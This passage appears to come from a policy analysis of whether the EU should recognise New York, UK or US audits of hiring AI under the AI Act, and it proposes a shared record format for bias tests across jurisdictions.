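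These objections rule out treating the rules as equivalent. New York's audit has no pass mark, so accepting it in the EU would remove most of the protection the AI Act is meant to give job applicants. The objections are weaker against accepting foreign assessors, provided the EU can inspect their work and suspend them. The EU could reasonably start with a UK agreement on medical and biometric AI.

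It wouldn't help the CV firm, which doesn't need an outside assessor in the EU. The firm would save more if the EU, the UK and the US agreed on a common record for each test, including the model version, the source of the applicants, the number in each group and the errors for each group. Each government could still set its own pass mark, and an employer in London could read a report written for Paris without guessing what the firm had measured.
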